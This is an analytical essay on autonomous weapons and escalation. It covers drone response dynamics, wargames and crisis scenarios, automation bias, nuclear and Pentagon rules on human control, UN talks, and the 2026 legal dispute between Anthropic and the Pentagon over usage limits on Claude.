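Each government can test its own machines, but not how they interact with the enemy's. Suppose, with invented figures, that country A programs its drones to answer any hostile act with 0.9 times the force they meet. If they fought copies of themselves, the violence would fall to about an eighth of its original level after ten exchanges, with each side responding once per exchange. But if they fought country B's drones, which answer with 1.5 times the force they meet, every exchange would multiply the violence by 1.35, making it twenty times as great after ten exchanges. The governments would have more than three hours to notice and intervene if each response took ten minutes, but only a minute and forty seconds if each took five seconds.

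Leys compares this danger to "flash crashes" on Wall Street, in which trading programs are thought to have driven each other into selling before anyone understood what was happening. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that several writers now warn of "flash wars", but argues that the literature dwells on such risks and neglects what AI might add to a state's bargaining position. Horowitz and colleagues cite Chinese scholars who expect a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. A programmer can't remove the uncertainty just by making the drones predictable because, as Leys points out, a perfectly predictable weapon is easy to beat.

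His five crisis scenarios show that autonomy does not always push in the same direction.

| Scenario in Leys | What the machine does | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish–Syrian border | A Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Russia blames the software | The United States can treat it as an accident and avoid a war, though leaders may still hold Russia responsible |
| Patrol in the South China Sea | An American drone rams a Chinese drone to protect a crewed fighter | Nobody dies, so neither side escalates much, but both send more patrols |
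| Korean border | Robot sentries replace American troops | South Korea doubts that America would fight for it |
| Attack on refugees | Stealthy uncrewed aircraft can strike without risking pilots | A president can enforce a red line more cheaply |
| War in the South China Sea | An American drone fires first at a Chinese radar; later a submersible that is out of contact breaks a ceasefire | Nobody can establish why the drone fired, and peace talks collapse |

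In the Korean case, Leys also considers programming the robots to strike North Korea if enough of its troops crossed the border. The threat would be credible only if the United States could not call the robots off, and a glitch or a large military exercise might then start a war. Such an order would count against the claim, but Leys imagined it and no government has announced it.

The scenarios are careful thought experiments, so they cannot show how often any of this would happen. There is also some evidence against one of them, in which Leys suggests that if nobody is to blame for a shot, there may be nobody to retaliate against. Experts surveyed by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg thought that an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if a rival's AI-enabled weapon had caused it than if only human operators had been involved, so an apology that blames the software might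 make matters worse.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance China, which had become the strongest power in East Asia. All four countries had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could produce escalation at machine speed.

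In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, the United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser. It then held an exercise with Japan near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched the exercise, but its AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans and failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. In response, the United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These were the first deaths, and Wong recalls that it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew, and the Americans were considering an attack on China's carriers when play ended.

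RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Foundation's account, though, the worst steps do not look especially fast. China's players took a harder line because the blockade had failed, and the allied players decided to sink the submarine after losing patience. The machines seem mainly to have caused confusion, as with the lone destroyer, and to have served as targets that both sides felt free to destroy. Lin-Greenberg's teams had also treated the loss of a drone as minor. In the RAND game, such losses accumulated until somebody attacked a crewed vessel.

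Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. This turns a standing permission into a threat, which is weak if the opponent can't see the setting or doesn't care. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The United States and Japan mostly followed the safer pattern, but China kept the initiative as a result. This was a single exploratory game, and other players might have stopped at the cargo ship, so it shows that such a sequence is conceivable but not how probable it is.

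### Making approval mean something

There is good historical evidence for allowing more time to deliberate, but almost no experimental evidence. Kennedy's day of delay over the U-2 kept him from acting on a misreading, and the Sokcho's crew would eventually have recognised the birds. The West Point study gave participants only seconds, so it cannot show whether more time would help a cabinet. Horowitz and colleagues point out that autonomous systems might sometimes give leaders more time. If a gun automatically stops an incoming missile, the president has no dead sailors to avenge and can wait for an investigation. This is a reason to let machines block attacks but require people to decide whether to retaliate.

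Independent sources helped Petrov, who knew that no radar had confirmed the launches, but the Patriot crew had none. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes users check the answer themselves, and that hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. The number of sources matters less than whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Manson, yet reports blame outdated intelligence for the strike on the school.

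Checking also becomes harder as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose one system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets, and its wary users catch 80 of the errors. A better system is wrong about only 10, but its trusting users catch 2. The better system still leads to fewer mistakes, 8 instead of 20. But its users miss four in five of its errors, and in a crisis a single mistake could start a war.

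A statement of the machine's confidence influences trained people. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so the label did not indicate how accurate the advice was. Such a label will help cadets only if it is accurate.

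Authority to stop has the weakest evidence behind it. The captain of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew both had it, but without time or separate information, the right to refuse did not save anyone. It also requires a working link to the weapon, which the Americans in Leys's last scenario had lost. Armed forces could test whether their officers use this authority by planting recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the officers approve. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Nobody can tell from a thousand approvals in a row whether the reviewer was careful or inattentive.

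Governments can also reduce how often somebody has to intervene. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports on a tabletop exercise about American and Chinese drones in the South China Sea, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The existing rules of the road often assume a crew, and some require a lookout, which an uncrewed boat cannot post. The participants thought that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own uncrewed craft even if China refused to, because care by one side would prevent some collisions. This is expert judgement rather than a measured result, but the invented drones above behave the same way. If country A cut its response from 0.9 to 0.6, each exchange with country B would multiply the violence by 0.9 instead of 1.35, and the fight would die down without B changing anything.

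## What laws and official policies reserve for humans

Most official rules about machines and the use of force concern either the launch of nuclear weapons or how a weapon picks its targets. A conventional military response to a crossed red line falls between the two. Governments and scholars usually cite five texts, and only one, an internal Pentagon order, has much binding force.

| Text | Decision it covers | Whom it binds | Waiver or exit | What it leaves open |
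|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, the UK and the US, 2022 | Informing and executing nuclear use | The three governments, politically | Any of them can change its policy | How much human involvement is enough |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The US and China, politically | Either can drop it | Warning, planning and verification |
| Section 1638, US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out a president's nuclear decision | The US government, as a statement of policy | It has no penalty, so needs no waiver | Whether a president may decide in advance |
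| US Directive 3000.09 | Design, approval and use of autonomous weapon systems | The Pentagon | The deputy secretary can waive senior review; the Pentagon can rewrite the text | Who decides on the resort to force |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Development and use of military AI | Endorsing states, politically | Any state can withdraw | Nuclear launch and the resort to force |

### Nuclear launch

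The 2022 working paper has the widest scope of the three nuclear texts. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted it to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or executing a decision to use nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). "Informing" covers the warning systems that alert a president to an attack. But the paper does not mention AI, and "involvement" could mean only that an officer glances at a screen. Shanahan, a retired American general, thinks a ban on automated launch is relatively easy to write. He worries more that AI in ordinary intelligence systems will influence leaders without their knowledge.

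In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was nonbinding and did not extend to warning or planning.

Under Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording appears in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section is headed "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion, but the summary by ETO, a research group that tracks AI laws, shows that it also sets out a policy.

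Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats Congress's policy as the one Biden and Xi had agreed on. But the presidents were talking about the decision itself, while Congress was talking about carrying out a decision that a president has already made. The Soviet Perimeter system, as most witnesses describe it, might have met Congress's standard, because officers in a bunker had to act before any missile could launch.

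In October 2024 the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security forbade agencies to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the Biden memorandum behind that framework "and associated guidance". This appears to have ended the ban. The change is not evidence that Trump wants a computer to launch missiles, and the new memorandum provides for a classified annex that could contain a replacement.

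A statute would be harder to undo than an official policy. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that a separate bill would ban. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with the defence spending bill.

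### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapon systems before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, which the United States used in 2019 to respond to the loss of a drone.

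"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that nobody can agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

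Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an updated directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The updated directive has to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the update could drop it.

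The Senate draft would write that phrase and the review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and take manual control, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the draft borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, but the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

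The military's organisation is changing faster than the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes its job as building and providing autonomous systems for the whole military. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command's development, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command will give future presidents more drones to use, but it does not change who may order an attack.

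The United States has promoted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy abroad, and by Horowitz's count sixty countries have endorsed it. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft repeated the 2022 promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

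### The UN talks, Russia and China

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, its parties met in Geneva and gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate such an instrument.

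The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that about a hundred states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

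A binding agreement on autonomous weapons would probably not have settled who decides to start a war. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Neither prohibition would cover a predictable missile aimed at an empty radar station, even if a computer launched it and the launch started a war.

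In these talks Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, assigns the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. That rules out giving a computer its own authority to use them, but the president could still switch on a system like Perimeter.

In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that are lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what their makers expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, China would give up almost nothing, since hardly any commander wants a weapon he can't stop. China has gone further on nuclear weapons. Horowitz names China, France, the United Kingdom and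 the United States among the states that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

North Korea moved in the opposite direction with a law of September 2022, which orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether officers or computers would launch the strike, and somebody would have to judge whether an attack had endangered the system. Such an attack would probably mean that war had begun, so the law does not refute the forecast about coercive crises, but it does show that a government may be willing to announce an automatic response.

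### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a $200 million contract. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use".

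On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In August a federal judge in California set aside one of the government's two supply chain risk designations of Anthropic, ruling that the statute concerned sabotage by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

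That second statute covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. Anthropic had argued that the law required malice. The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as holding that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company might stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates.

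In October, Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic had asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, warning that it exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

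Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have settled who decides to resort to force. If a president decided to attack a missile base and sent drones that used Claude to find and strike targets by themselves, a person would have decided to use force, but the attack would break Anthropic's terms. If software instead concluded that an opponent had crossed a red line and sent targets to a missile crew with orders to fire at any coordinates they received, the decision to attack would have come from the software. Anthropic's limit might not cover that case, because people would fire the weapon and it may not count as fully autonomous.

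A supplier's terms also apply only to its own product, and a government can buy another. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says observers largely consider this provision a response to the Anthropic dispute. If every supplier agrees to "all lawful use", the law will be the main outside limit on how the Pentagon uses the software.

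### An order that no text clearly forbids

During a crisis over an island, an American president could sign a secret order that takes effect if an enemy missile hits an American ship. A land-based battery would then immediately fire conventional missiles at three named airfields, without further approval. Such an order would clearly count against the forecast that leaders will keep the decision to use force.

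The three nuclear texts do not apply. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system by its ability to select and engage targets, but here the president has selected the targets and the machine selects only when to fire. The Pentagon's lawyers could therefore argue that the battery is semi-autonomous, a category for weapons that engage targets a person has already chosen. This category is mostly exempt from senior review. The battery would still have to allow appropriate human judgment, but the president has already decided how, where and why to use it, and has described when.

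The Political Declaration calls for senior oversight, which a president's signature presumably provides. The Senate draft would go further by requiring someone to supervise the battery and be able to stop it. That would put a human on the loop, but it would not prohibit the order. The UN Charter restricts the strike to self-defence, whoever or whatever decides on it. The strike would therefore be unlawful if, say, the missile had hit the ship by accident, but lawyers would establish that afterwards.

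Constitutional rules come closer to reserving the decision to use force for humans because they assign decisions to particular people. In the United States, Congress has the power to declare war and the president commands the forces. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must usually end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress approves. Neither deadline would prevent a strike that could destroy three airfields within an hour.

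By statute, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, "unless otherwise directed by the President". Another statute lets the president delegate many of his legal functions to agency heads and Senate-confirmed officials. Trump's memorandum is more explicit, defining the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". A computer is not an individual, so this definition excludes it from the chain.

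That would rule out giving software a general's authority to decide whether to attack, but it may not rule out the battery. The president could say that he made the decision himself, in advance, and that the computer only detects whether his condition has been met. A critic could answer that nobody has judged the event itself. American courts have usually avoided disputes over war powers, so they are unlikely to settle this one.

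Other constitutions also give leaders some freedom to use force without specific legislative approval beforehand. Germany's parliament must normally approve armed deployments abroad in advance, but in an emergency it can do so afterwards. British prime ministers can order a strike without a vote in the House of Commons, though by convention they often seek one. Russia's upper house must approve the use of forces abroad, and in February 2022 it gave President Putin that approval in very general terms. The emergency exceptions exist because an attack may leave no time to consult legislators.

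Closing this gap would take a rule that any attack on another state requires a decision by someone with authority, made after the triggering event. The rule would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles. It would also have to specify whether a local commander can make the decision, since standing permissions already let commanders fire in self-defence.

### Do these texts restrain anyone?

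The nuclear promises mostly seem to describe what the states making them would do anyway. The 2022 paper presents human control as "long-standing policy". France, the United Kingdom and the United States all keep nuclear-armed submarines at sea, so by Horowitz's argument about second-strike capability, they have little use for automatic launch. North Korea, which has much less reason to be confident that it could strike back after an attack, wrote automatic launch into law. Leaders also want to keep control themselves, so their compliance is weak evidence that the promises restrain them.

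Guidance without legal force can also have little effect on the people meant to follow it. In October 2026 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts authorised for its responsible AI office. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the review's director as saying of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

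The best evidence that binding rules would matter is that governments resist them. A government that never expected to want an autonomous weapon would lose little by accepting a treaty or a supplier's limits. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, originally by Bloomberg, quotes a Pentagon official's statement that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But it also reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage AI initiating actions while humans monitor it. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

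Governments may also object on principle to letting a company or a foreign veto limit their armed forces, even if they have no plan to do what the limit forbids. That objection was a large part of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. All this resistance concerns weapons. None of the year's main proposals included a rule requiring a human decision before any automatic attack on another state, so the resistance does not show how leaders would react to one. They might accept it readily because they already intend to keep that decision, or refuse it to preserve the option of an automatic response.

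Procedure may be a more practical restraint on a president than any promise. A president who wanted the battery in the example would need engineers to build it, lawyers to review it and officers to keep it switched on, and any of them could object or leak the plan. They can already cite Directive 3000.09 to ask for a review, and a clear statutory ban would give them grounds to refuse.
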